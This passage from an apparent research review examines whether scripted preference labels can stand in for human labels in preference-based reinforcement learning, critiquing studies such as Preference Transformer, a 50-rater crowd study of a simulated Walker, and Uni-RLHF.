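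A fixed error rate is an incomplete model even of honest mistakes. It leaves out which pairs of clips are mislabeled, and the share of wrong labels alone is a poor guide to the damage. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared uniform random flips with errors that depend on the clips. It mainly tested *RIME* (2024), an algorithm that finds labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions and corrects them. With 40% of labels wrong, *RIME* earned an average return of 309 on Cheetah-run when the errors were random, but 0.04 when they fell on pairs of similar clips that the reward model also separated poorly. On Walker-walk, errors concentrated on similar clips did less harm than random ones, with returns of 360 and 120 respectively.

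*RIME* also often failed to beat algorithms with no protection against wrong labels. It missed first place in 94% of Li and colleagues' conditions on Cheetah-run, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The last two figures are better than the 75% expected by chance with four algorithms in the comparison. Li and colleagues invented their labeling errors too. Some of these errors depend on what the reward model is unsure about, which a human rater cannot know. Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to find out how often people make such errors.

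A poor result on B-Pref is therefore more informative than a good one. If an algorithm fails when 10% of labels are flipped at random, there is little reason to expect it to learn well from people. Success shows that it can average out noise in a known reward function, which is only part of what learning from people requires. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) makes a similar point about scripted teachers in general. It reports results with them "for reference purposes" and warns against treating their labels as interchangeable with human ones.

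### The same noise models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use B-Pref's teachers, sometimes in altered form. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that groups users with similar tastes and trains one robot policy for each group. Its 30 simulated users judge single clips as good or bad. To make the labels more realistic, the program draws one of B-Pref's five error types at random for each label, a kind of mixture not tested in the B-Pref paper. The errors altered 16% of the labels in the milder setting and 28% in the harsher one. Kim and colleagues note that earlier papers often add such noise "to strengthen the credibility of studies that rely on scripted labelers".

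The objection that every teacher wants the same thing applies only partly to Kim and colleagues' simulated users. These users differ in how much weight they give to three qualities, which for Hopper and Walker are energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait, so two users can disagree about a clip without either being wrong. But the experimenters wrote the formulas for all three qualities and used the same formulas to measure how satisfied each user was with the result. Kim and colleagues plan to extend the method to real human preferences.

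Later papers that borrow B-Pref's names do not always use them for the same behaviour. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, say that they follow B-Pref's Equal teacher, but when two segments score within a set percentage of each other, their program returns a random preference instead of a tie. For the example pair and a threshold of 10%, B-Pref's Equal teacher could answer "tie", while theirs picks B half the time. This change makes the teacher harmful rather than helpful. On Walker-walk at that threshold, PEBBLE's return was only about 350 out of a possible 1,000, while Driss and colleagues' own method, which trains several different agents to make the segments easier to tell apart, reached about 750. Because the teachers differ, these results are not comparable with B-Pref's results for "Equal".

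*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* adds a hostile teacher, which usually prefers the segment with less task reward, by setting $\beta$ to −1. When one of four simulated experts was hostile, PEBBLE's success rate on Sweep Into stayed near zero. PEBBLE ignores who gave each label, so this setup is roughly equivalent to a Mistake teacher with a 25% error rate. The paper's method learns which experts to distrust and reverses the labels of those who consistently disagree with the rest, and it succeeded about 85% of the time. Reversal works because the hostile expert's preferences follow the negated task reward. The paper warns that reversing a dissenter's labels could override valid preferences when people have legitimately different values.

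## Preference Transformer: expert labels and scripted labels on the same recorded data

Lee and colleagues chose the errors in B-Pref's synthetic labels without fitting them to human labels. A more direct approach is to collect human and synthetic labels for the same behaviour and train agents on each. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with twelve recorded datasets in *Preference Transformer*. Their main aim was to introduce a new type of reward model, which they compared with two older types using both kinds of label, so their results also show whether the source of the labels affects which type performs best.

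### The recordings and the labels

The datasets cover three kinds of task. In AntMaze, the four-legged Ant has to reach a goal in a medium or large maze. The locomotion datasets include a medium-expert and a "medium-replay" recording for both Hopper and Walker. The medium-replay recordings contain the varied behaviour a partly trained agent produced while learning. In the other four datasets, human operators steer a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or move a can into a bin.

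A program drew pairs of segments at random from each recording. The authors watched each pair as three-second clips of 100 time steps and chose the better clip, or a neutral option if they couldn't decide.

| Task | Pairs labelled per recording | Rule for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 100 (medium maze), 1,000 (large maze) | Reach the goal quickly; mark down an ant that has fallen or is heading away from the goal, even if it is closer |
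| Hopper | 500 (medium-replay), 100 (medium-expert) | Move far to the right with little energy; mark down unsteady landings, even if the robot travels further |
| Walker | 500 (medium-replay), 100 (medium-expert) | As for Hopper, but mark down slips, near-falls and walking on one leg |
| Robot arm | 100 (one skilled operator), 500 (six operators of mixed skill) | Grasp the object; how far it moves breaks ties |

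The reported labelling times look wrong. Kim and colleagues report ten minutes or less for most datasets, including some with 500 pairs. That would be at most 1.2 seconds per pair, less than half the length of one clip. They also report one to two hours for the medium-expert recordings, which had only 100 pairs each, so they may have swapped some of the figures.

The synthetic labels came from an oracle. The researchers fitted each reward model to each set of labels and used it to assign a reward to every recorded step. They then trained an agent with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that avoids estimating the value of actions absent from the recorded data. Each result is the average of eight runs. Results for the robot arm are success rates, and all others are scores on D4RL's scale.

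### Rewards that depend on history

Kim and colleagues call the standard reward model, which scores each time step on its own, a Markovian reward (MR). Its reward can't reflect whether the ant has just walked in a circle unless the current observation reveals it. Their second model, the non-Markovian reward (NMR), uses a recurrent network that retains information from earlier in the segment, so its reward for step 10 can depend on steps 1 to 10. Like MR, it gives every step equal weight when adding up the rewards.

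Preference Transformer also drops the equal weights. It assumes that a rater prefers segment 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1} + e^{G_2}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, \hat{r}_t.$$

The reward $\hat{r}_t$ depends on steps 1 to $t$, while the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including what happens after step $t$. The weights come from an attention layer:

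$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_{t'}}}.$$

The network computes vectors $q_i$ and $k_i$ for each step $i$. The attention from step $i$ to all $H$ steps sums to 1 and is larger for steps $t$ whose $k_t$ better matches $q_i$. The weight $w_t$ is the average attention that step $t$ receives, so the weights sum to 1 and $G$ is a weighted average.

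Suppose an ant makes fast progress for two steps and then flips over, earning rewards of 2, 2 and −2, while a slower ant earns 0.5 at every step. With equal weights, the first ant averages 0.67, more than the slower ant's 0.5. If the network gives the flip a weight of 0.6 and the other two steps 0.2 each, the first ant's score drops to 0.4 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.4. The slower ant still scores 0.5, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer it with probability 0.71. In AntMaze clips, the learned weights did rise sharply when the ant flipped or turned towards the goal.

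However, IQL trains the agent on $\hat{r}_t$ alone, without the weights. In the example, the first ant's rewards still add up to more than the second's, 2 against 1.5. The weights can only help indirectly, by changing which rewards the network learns. Kim and colleagues leave training the agent with the weights for future work.

The agent also receives only the current observation, although its reward may depend on the previous 99 steps. When Kim and colleagues gave it the last predicted reward as a form of history, the transformer's average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion, perhaps because IQL's settings were chosen for agents without this input.

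### The ranking changed with the teacher

These are the average scores for each group of four datasets. The last column is for an agent trained with IQL directly on the task reward.

| Tasks | Labels | Per-step (MR) | Recurrent (NMR) | Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
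| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

With human labels, the transformer had the highest average in all three groups, and on locomotion it almost matched the agent trained on the task reward. In 40 blind trials, the authors also preferred its AntMaze agents to those from the other two models.

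On the locomotion tasks, the transformer beat the per-step model by 21.3 points with human labels but by only 0.5 with scripted ones. The recurrent model beat both when the labels were scripted, so a researcher who tested only with scripted labels would have picked it for these tasks. Kim and colleagues conclude that scripted teachers can produce misleading results, and they call for a new benchmark.

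The AntMaze results cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' explanation for the transformer's success, which is that it captures how people judge behaviour over time. The transformer led the per-step model by 29.2 points with human labels and still led by 23.7 with scripted labels, which fit the per-step model's assumptions exactly. Most of its advantage on AntMaze therefore can't come from modelling human judgement better. Kim and colleagues also suggest that access to history gives the transformer a better-shaped reward. That is plausible, but a larger or better-tuned network might have the same effect.

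The AntMaze averages also hide large differences in both directions. On one large-maze recording, the transformer scored 42.4 with human labels and 23.1 with scripted ones, while on the other it scored 19.6 with human labels and 44.5 with scripted ones. Its two averages are nearly equal, at 49.35 and 50.00, but this looks like a coincidence rather than a sign that the two kinds of label are interchangeable.

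### One weak baseline explains much of the locomotion gap

Most of the transformer's lead on locomotion comes from one dataset, Hopper's medium-replay recording. With human labels, the transformer scored 84.5 on it and the per-step model scored only 11.6, though the per-step model reached 62.8 with scripted labels. Without this dataset, the transformer's average lead with human labels falls from 21.3 points to 4.1.

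*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) includes a new version of the per-step model, fitted to the same human labels and also combined with IQL. This version scored 70.2 on this dataset and averaged 87.8 on the four locomotion datasets, more than the transformer's 83.7. The paper attributes the results to careful tuning of the reward model and to extra training examples made by cutting the labelled segments into shorter pieces. Tuning matters because a reward model underfits the labels if it is trained for too few steps and overfits them if it is trained for too many.

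So a per-step model can learn Hopper from human labels. The original comparison seems to have measured the quality of an implementation as much as the value of using history. Kim and colleagues were still right to be wary of scripted labels, because the same poorly performing implementation reached 62.8 with them. Scripted labels are perfectly consistent with a per-step reward, which may make them easier for a badly tuned model to fit. *Inverse Preference Learning* has no AntMaze results, so it doesn't show how much tuning would narrow the gap there.

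### Where people and the script disagreed

Kim and colleagues also compared the expert and scripted labels pair by pair. They plot agreement for each task and describe disagreement as "quite high" on all of them, but give no percentages in the text.

They also released two sets of pen-handling labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradict the task reward, so at most 40% and 45% agree with it. Each set has only 100 pairs, so these rates have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If labels were unrelated to the task reward, about 3% of 100-pair sets would contain 60 or more contradictions.

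Kim and colleagues use an AntMaze example to explain the disagreement, in which the person takes the ant's direction into account and the script doesn't. Suppose one ant starts 4 metres from the goal and wanders off to 6, while another starts at 10 metres and walks to within 8. A script that scores closeness ranks the first ant higher because it is nearer throughout, but a person sees that it is going the wrong way and prefers the second. In two other examples, the script favoured an ant that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, and did not account for a walker's fall.

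These examples don't quite match the paper's description of the script. AntMaze's task reward is zero everywhere except near the goal, so a script that summed it would label most pairs as ties. To prefer the ant closer to the goal, the script must have used something else, probably the distance to the goal.

The example also does not show that a reward needs memory. The ant's velocity is part of the reward model's input, so a per-step reward could favour movement towards the goal and agree with the person. The script failed because it used a poor rule. As with the upright Ant in 2017, a programmer could have given the script the rule that the human raters followed.

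Kim and colleagues don't report how often two raters agreed with each other, or how often one rater gave the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement with the script could be ordinary human error. The examples show that people sometimes have good reasons to disagree with the script, but not how often.

### The effect of the teacher depends on the learning algorithm

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* introduces DPPO, an algorithm that doesn't learn a reward. It trains a network to predict which of two segments a rater would prefer, then adjusts the policy so that its actions are closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the other one. The paper compares DPPO with two versions of Preference Transformer, one that trains its agent with IQL, as in the original, and one that uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated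 value of actions that are poorly represented in the recorded data.

With human labels, DPPO averaged 78.8 across six locomotion datasets, while Preference Transformer averaged 67.8 with IQL and 62.2 with CQL. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version scored about the same as before, but the CQL version scored much lower.

Scripted labels made the weakest method look worse here, whereas in Kim and colleagues' locomotion results they made the weaker methods look better. The two transformer versions used the same type of reward model, so whether the teacher matters seems to depend partly on the algorithm that trains the agent. With five runs per method, some of the drop may be chance. But if the pattern is real, researchers can't correct for using an oracle by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

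### Authors as raters

Kim and colleagues labeled the data in these experiments themselves, knowing the tasks and their reward functions. They present this as a way to get clean labels, since crowd workers can be careless and take effort to train. They leave tests with crowd workers to future work. For the DPPO experiments, that paper's authors also provided the half-cheetah and kitchen labels themselves, following the same procedure.

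Expert labels are probably closer to the task reward than most people's labels would be. The rules for Hopper and Walker include low energy use as a criterion, which Christiano and colleagues left out of their tasks because raters can't see it. An expert can guess from a robot's gait what the task reward would penalise, but an outsider may not know what to look for. If these experts often disagreed with the script, outsiders might disagree with it even more.

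The raters also knew which hypothesis the labels would test. Their rules gave falls, slips and wrong turns priority over distance, and the transformer's weights are meant to pick out such moments. This wasn't obviously unfair, since all three reward models learned from the same labels, but a team with no stake in the result might have written rules that favoured the transformer less.

### High scores from poor rewards

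Researchers still use these labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests a new method on the Hopper, Walker and pen labels, and flips up to 40% of them at random to imitate careless raters. It also measures how well each learned reward correlates with the task reward, step by step. The results suggest that some of the recordings are poor tests of label quality.

On Hopper's medium-expert recording, the transformer's reward had a correlation of −0.09 with the task reward, but its agent scored 89.6, compared with 80.8 for an agent trained on the task reward. A well-shaped reward may correlate poorly with the task reward because it credits useful movements earlier. That explanation is less convincing for Walker's medium-expert recording, where flipping 40% of the labels changed the correlation from 0.50 to −0.14 but lowered the score only from 109.7 to 93.7. DPPO's score there fell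 only from 108.7 to 108.6.

Shin et al. (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same weakness in many offline tasks, where a trivial reward function was enough to produce a good policy. Those tasks are therefore unsuitable for evaluating learned rewards. A trivial reward is probably enough because an agent kept close to mostly good recorded behaviour can do well regardless of the labels.

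AntMaze looks more sensitive to the reward, since the recurrent model scored 0 on one recording and 63 on another with human labels. But its recordings use a new random goal in each episode, while the test environment always uses the same one. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* excluded AntMaze for this reason. In that paper's experiments, making the test goals random too reduced IQL's average score with the task reward from 60.8 to 7.3. Kim and colleagues' comparison is still fair, because all their agents faced the same fixed goal, but it is weak evidence of how well the agents would reach other goals.

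*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mostly avoids D4RL because offline algorithms can do well there with wrong rewards, but it does use the pen labels. Its agents scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two pen recordings. In the earlier DPPO experiments, agents trained on the same labels scored 76.3 and 75.1, while IQL with the true task reward scored 53.8 and 51.3. Agents trained on labels that contradict the task reward more often than not therefore scored higher on that reward than agents trained on the reward itself. The experts may have seen something useful that the task reward doesn't measure, but it seems at least as likely that these scores depend more on the recordings and the algorithms than on the labels.

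## Fifty raters per comparison: the crowd study of a walking robot

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple wanted to find out whether results with synthetic labels also hold with human labels. They gave each pair of clips to 50 people from an in-house crowdsourcing platform, whereas Kim and colleagues labelled their own clips and knew the reward function behind the tasks. Metcalf's team trained agents on the majority answers and compared them with agents trained on an oracle's labels. They criticised earlier papers for adding human labels only as a brief demonstration of a new method.

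### Three tasks for one robot

The robot was the DMControl Walker, which had to stand, walk or run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on crowd labels, on an oracle's labels and on the task reward itself, with ten runs of each. All the agents used soft actor-critic for 500,000 steps. The reward models came from an earlier method by Metcalf and colleagues, in which the model also learns how actions change the robot's state and so needs fewer labels.

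The agents first explored for 10,000 steps without any task. Ten rounds of labelling followed, one every 20,000 steps, ending at step 190,000. In each round, a program picked 200 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, and 50 people judged every pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell". The study used the majority answer as the label and dropped pairs with a majority for "cannot tell", which removed at most 27 pairs in any round. Each training run used a random 100 of the remaining pairs from each round, or 1,000 labels in total, but all ten human-label runs drew on the same crowd answers.

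The study had 2,033 participants in 46 countries. They gave 138 answers each on average, and one person gave 1,897. The total was about 280,000 answers, or 311 hours of work at four seconds per answer. Ten full rounds for three tasks would have needed 300,000 answers. Raters may have judged each first-round pair for all three tasks at once, which would explain the shortfall, since the clips in that round were the same for every task.

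For walking, the raters got the Walker instructions that Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017. Metcalf and colleagues wrote similar instructions for standing and running.

### What the oracle rewarded

The oracle's labels for walking came from a task reward that multiplies a posture score by a speed factor. Code adapted from dm_control, the software behind the benchmark, contains a reward of this form:

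$$r = \frac{3h + u}{4} \times \frac{1 + 5s}{6}.$$

The height term $h$ is 1 if the torso is at least 1.2 metres above the ground, and falls towards 0 below that. The term $u$ is 1 for a vertical torso and 0 for an upside-down one. The speed term $s$ grows in proportion to forward speed until it reaches 1 at a target speed, which the same code sets at 1 metre per second for walking and 8 for running. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) also uses 8 metres per second as its pass mark for running. The standing task rewards only posture.

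A Walker that stands still with perfect posture therefore earns the full reward on the standing task and a sixth of the full reward on the other two. On the walking task, all speeds above 1 metre per second earn the same reward, so running lowers the agent's reward only if its posture suffers.

### Equal until the labelling stopped

The scores below are normalised returns, averaged over each period of training.

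| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole of training | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Whole of training | Synthetic | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

In the early period the two sources differ by at most 0.02, but the spreads are large, from 0.12 to 0.28, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. In the later period the spreads shrink to between 0.03 and 0.05, and the oracle's leads of 0.35, 0.11 and 0.07 are unlikely to be due to chance.

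The agents trained on human labels did not get worse after step 190,000. On walking and running, they narrowed the gap with the reference agent, but the agents trained on synthetic labels narrowed it more. On standing, the human-label agents stayed at about 0.6, while the synthetic-label agents nearly matched the reference.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd could no longer guide the agents once the agents' behaviour came close to the target. But the labels also stopped at step 190,000, so the agents trained for the remaining 310,000 steps with no new labels to correct the reward model. A small fault in a reward model can do more damage the longer an agent exploits it. The gap could therefore come from bad labels in the last rounds, or from faults from earlier rounds that only showed later. A few more rounds of crowd labels after step 190,000 would have helped to distinguish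 these explanations.

### One round on identical clips

Only the first round separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the clips, because all the agents had behaved identically up to then. Afterward, the agents trained on human and synthetic labels behaved differently and so produced different clips. For the first-round comparison, Metcalf and colleagues had the crowd and the oracle label the same clips, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and let the agents learn for 20,000 steps.

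| Task | Human labels | Synthetic labels | Human lead | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Human labels gave better scores on all three tasks, but the paper doesn't report the spread of these scores. If the runs varied by about 0.2, as many did in the early period, each lead would have a standard error of about 0.09, and only the lead on walking would be twice that. The advantage was also short-lived, since it doesn't appear in the averages up to step 190,000. The evidence that people are better teachers at the start of training is therefore fairly weak.

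Running had the lowest label agreement but also the smallest gap in performance. Metcalf and colleagues infer that human and synthetic labels don't need to match closely for the agents to perform alike. A simpler explanation is that no agent had learned to run yet, as running is the hardest of the three tasks. A score of 1.01 only means that the agent matched the reference agent at the same early stage. Agents trained on crowd labels, oracle labels and the task reward all finished within about 5% of each other. If even the true reward gives no visible advantage after 20,000 steps, wrong labels can't hurt performance much.

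The reward formula may explain why people and the oracle disagreed most about running. In the first round the robot has learned nothing about any task, so most clips probably show it flailing slowly. Suppose it moves at 0.1 metres per second in one clip and 0.3 in the other. The extra speed raises the speed factor from 0.25 to 0.42 on the walking task but only from 0.18 to 0.20 on the running task, so the oracle's running label depends almost entirely on posture. A person judging which clip shows better running will probably look for forward movement instead.

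Metcalf and colleagues suggest instead that people and the oracle agree more on easier tasks. But standing, the easiest task for the reference agent, came second to walking in both agreement and human lead. The difference in agreement between standing and walking is also within sampling error for 173 pairs. With only three tasks, agreement and human lead would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

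### Ties and majority votes

The agreement rates understate how often people picked the same winner as the oracle when they chose one. The oracle declares a tie only if two clips earn exactly the same reward, which never happened in the first round, so every human tie counts as a mismatch. If a fifth of the crowd's labels on running were ties, an agreement of 0.58 would mean that people and the oracle picked the same winner in 73% of the other pairs. The paper plots the distribution of ties but gives no percentage.

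Metcalf and colleagues credit these ties for the human lead in the first round. This is plausible, since B-Pref's Equal teacher also beat the oracle on some tasks by declaring ties. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ties. They could have tested it by removing the ties from the crowd's labels, or letting the oracle declare some, and training again. The lead could also have come from better labels on the pairs where people did choose a winner, for instance because they rewarded the first signs of getting up.

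The majority vote also limits what the study can show about learning from one person's labels. If individual raters choose the better clip 60% of the time, the majority of 50 raters will choose it about 90% of the time. The near-equal scores before step 190,000 came from the consensus of 50 people. A person teaching a robot at home has no crowd to average out mistakes, so their labels would probably do worse.

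Majority labels also discard information. A vote of 21 to 19 with ten ties can produce the same label as a vote of 50 to 0. The standard loss accepts fractional labels, so a reward model could learn from the vote shares, but Metcalf and colleagues did not try this. A close vote may also mean that groups of raters want different things. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* suggests that such conflicts make it hard for current algorithms to learn from crowd labels.

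However, the majority vote makes the late gap easier to interpret. Ibarz and colleagues attributed part of the gap between human and synthetic labels in Atari games to random labelling mistakes. Voting among 50 raters removes most random mistakes, so the gap in this study probably has some other cause.

### Raters agreed more as their agents fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement among raters with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance. Real Statistics' *Fleiss’ Kappa* builds it from pairs of raters. Suppose $n$ people judge item $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them give answer $j$. The share of rater pairs that give the same answer is

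$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}^2 - n}{n(n-1)}.$$

Let $\bar{P}$ be the average of $p_i$ over all items, and let $q_j$ be the overall share of answer $j$. Two raters who answered at random in those proportions would agree with probability $P_e = \sum_j q_j^2$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Suppose every pair of clips splits the raters in the same proportions, and the left clip is the more popular one in half the pairs. Kappa is 0.10 if 29 of the 50 raters choose the more popular clip, 9 choose the other, 10 say "equal" and 2 can't tell. It is 0.45 if those counts are 41, 4, 4 and 1. Real votes vary more from pair to pair, but the rise is clearly large.

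On the scale Metcalf and colleagues use, 0.45 counts as "moderate" agreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, which reproduces the scale, notes that kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so part of the change could come from a change in the number of ties. But in the example, the share of rater pairs that agree also rises, from 0.40 to 0.68.

The crowd agreed least at the start, when its labels worked as well as the oracle's or better, and most in the last round, just before the agents trained on its labels fell behind the oracle's. High agreement among raters evidently doesn't guarantee a high score. *AlignDiff* (2023) reports that annotators of simulated robots agreed well on concrete qualities of movement but less well on how human a movement looked. Such agreement shows that people apply the same criterion, but the task reward may use a different one.

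Metcalf and colleagues report as one of their main findings that comparisons get harder for people as the agent improves, but later in the paper they take the rise in agreement as a sign that comparisons get easier. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The frequency of ties suggests that whether comparisons get harder or easier depends on the task. Ties became steadily rarer on standing, but on walking and running they became rarer at first and then more common again, and by the last round they were about as frequent as clear preferences.

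### Why dropping contested pairs did not help

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether it helps to leave out pairs that raters disagree about, since the labels for those pairs may be unreliable. Using pairs from the first round, they trained reward models on the 100 with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or a random 100.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
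| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The least-agreed pairs did worst on every task, but the most-agreed pairs did worse than a random selection on standing and walking.

The way they scored agreement may explain this. The score for each pair is the distance of the votes from an even split, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If $x$ holds the shares of the vote for the two clips, the score is

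$$a = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert - 1}{\sqrt{2} - 1}.$$

The paper multiplies by $\sqrt{2} - 1$ instead of dividing, which looks like a misprint because it would give a unanimous vote a score of 0.17. A vote of 50 to 0 scores 1, and a vote of 25 to 25 scores 0. But the paper also uses 0 to represent a tie. If a vote for "equal" counts half towards each clip, a pair that all 50 raters call equal also scores 0, even though they all agree. Keeping only the highest-scoring pairs would then remove most of the ties, which Metcalf and colleagues think gave people their early lead. On standing, the filtered human labels scored 0.55, almost the same as the oracle's 0.54.

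It was also a hard round for testing a filter. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so most of the "most-agreed" 100 were contested too. With only 173 pairs available, the top and bottom 100 shared 27 pairs. The same filter might have worked better in the last rounds, which had many more clear votes to choose from.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports something similar for language models that write summaries. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Excluding the workers who agreed least with others did not help. Labels that looked doubtful still seem to have carried useful information.

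### Could people not see the difference, or did they want something else?

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the late gap to people's difficulty in telling good behaviour from slightly better behaviour once both clips are decent, while the oracle can detect a difference of a hundredth of a point. The raters may instead have been able to tell the clips apart, but agreed on a goal that the task reward doesn't measure.

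Agreement among people can help distinguish these explanations. If people can't see the differences, they should declare more ties or split their votes, and so agree with one another less. If they share a goal of their own, they should agree with one another but disagree with the oracle.

Standing fits the idea of a shared goal much better. In the later rounds, raters agreed with each other more on standing than on the other tasks, yet over training as a whole their labels for it matched the oracle's least often. Standing also had by far the largest gap in performance. Its agents stayed at about 0.6 of the reference return, still far from the target as the task reward defines it, so there should have been plenty of visible differences between clips.

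It isn't clear what the raters who judged standing preferred instead. They may have preferred a steady posture with bent knees. With the reward's default settings, a Walker that keeps its torso vertical but only 0.9 metres high earns about 0.67 per step, so an agent could appear to most people to be standing and still score not far above 0.6. This is only an illustration, and the instructions may also have misled the raters.

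On walking there is more direct evidence, since the agent trained on human labels ran instead. The instructions encouraged this, because they put movement to the right first and set no upper limit on speed. The task reward stops counting speed at 1 metre per second. Consider two late clips:

| | Upright walk at 1.2 m/s | Leaning run at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Vertical, torso above 1.2 m | 30 degrees forward, torso at 1.0 m |
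| Reward per step, walking task | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Reward per step, running task | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Choice of a rater who follows the walking instructions | | Preferred |

On the walking task, the oracle prefers the upright walk and the rater prefers the run. On the running task, the oracle would also prefer the run. The conflict on walking can arise only once an agent reaches 1 metre per second, so human and synthetic labels should diverge late in training on walking but not on running. As expected, label agreement on walking fell in the last two rounds, while on running it rose slightly.

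The raters' shared goal here may have come from the experimenters, who asked for speed when they wanted a walk. More raters or more careful ones would not have fixed that, and neither would the task reward, which gives a running agent the full score for speed. Metcalf and colleagues note that the results for walking and running might be swapped, because they could not tell whether the "run" agent ever had both feet in the air.

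Limits of perception probably had some effect on the walking and running tasks, where ties became more common again in the second half of labelling. The smaller gaps on these tasks, 0.11 and 0.07, are consistent with both causes.

Other experiments show that people do care about things this kind of reward leaves out. In *PEBBLE* (2021), a Walker trained on the task reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Another Walker, trained with 200 human labels, used both legs. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a cheetah trained on synthetic labels moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, whereas one trained on human labels moved more naturally. In both papers, the researchers rated the behavior themselves and chose what to look for, so these results show that such preferences exist but not how common they are in a crowd.

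Raters may also share beliefs about what the robot can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. If most raters expect a wobbling robot to fall, most of them may mark it down even in a clip where it stays up and earns full reward.

Metcalf and colleagues could have tested the two explanations directly by asking new raters to compare the trained agents. If those raters preferred the agents trained on human labels, the low scores would reflect a difference in the crowd's goal. If they preferred the agents trained on synthetic labels, the crowd would have failed to teach what it wanted. The study already had 2,033 participants, so this test would have added little to the cost.

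### Endorsement in the abstract, warning in the conclusion

In the abstract, Metcalf and colleagues write that their results "justify the use of synthetic labellers to develop and ablate PbRL methods". (Ablating a method means removing parts of it to see which matter.) In the conclusion, they call the gap at the end of training "especially concerning" and warn that findings about algorithms tested with synthetic labels may not carry over to people, but add that such findings are likely to hold until the final round of labelling.

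The data support the warning better than the endorsement. Developers and researchers who run ablations need to know which of two algorithms is better, and this study trained only one. Synthetic labels would still rank algorithms correctly if human labels lowered every algorithm's score by the same amount. Kim and colleagues' locomotion results suggest that this isn't a safe assumption, because the ranking changed with the source of the labels. Metcalf and colleagues themselves criticise earlier studies with human labels for not comparing algorithms.

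The qualification about the final round is also larger than it seems, because it excludes the last 62% of training, including the finished agent that a user would get. For the early part of training, the results support using an oracle to check that an algorithm learns at a reasonable rate from 1,000 good labels. But a developer who saw the standing agent reach 0.96 with synthetic labels would have had no reason to expect it to reach only 0.61 with labels from a crowd.

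## Uni-RLHF: crowd labels and scripted labels across 24 control datasets

Metcalf and colleagues trained all their agents with one learning algorithm, so their study can't show whether the effect of the label source depends on the algorithm. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared crowd labels with scripted ones on 24 D4RL datasets, using three offline algorithms and two types of reward model. They also released the labels, which several later papers have used for training.

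### Workers, rules and a filter

About 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45 supplied the human labels. They came from many professions and had no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. For each recording, they compared 2,000 pairs of clips and chose the left clip, the right clip or "equal". Clips lasted 4 seconds for the locomotion tasks and AntMaze, and 3.3 seconds for Adroit, where a simulated robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

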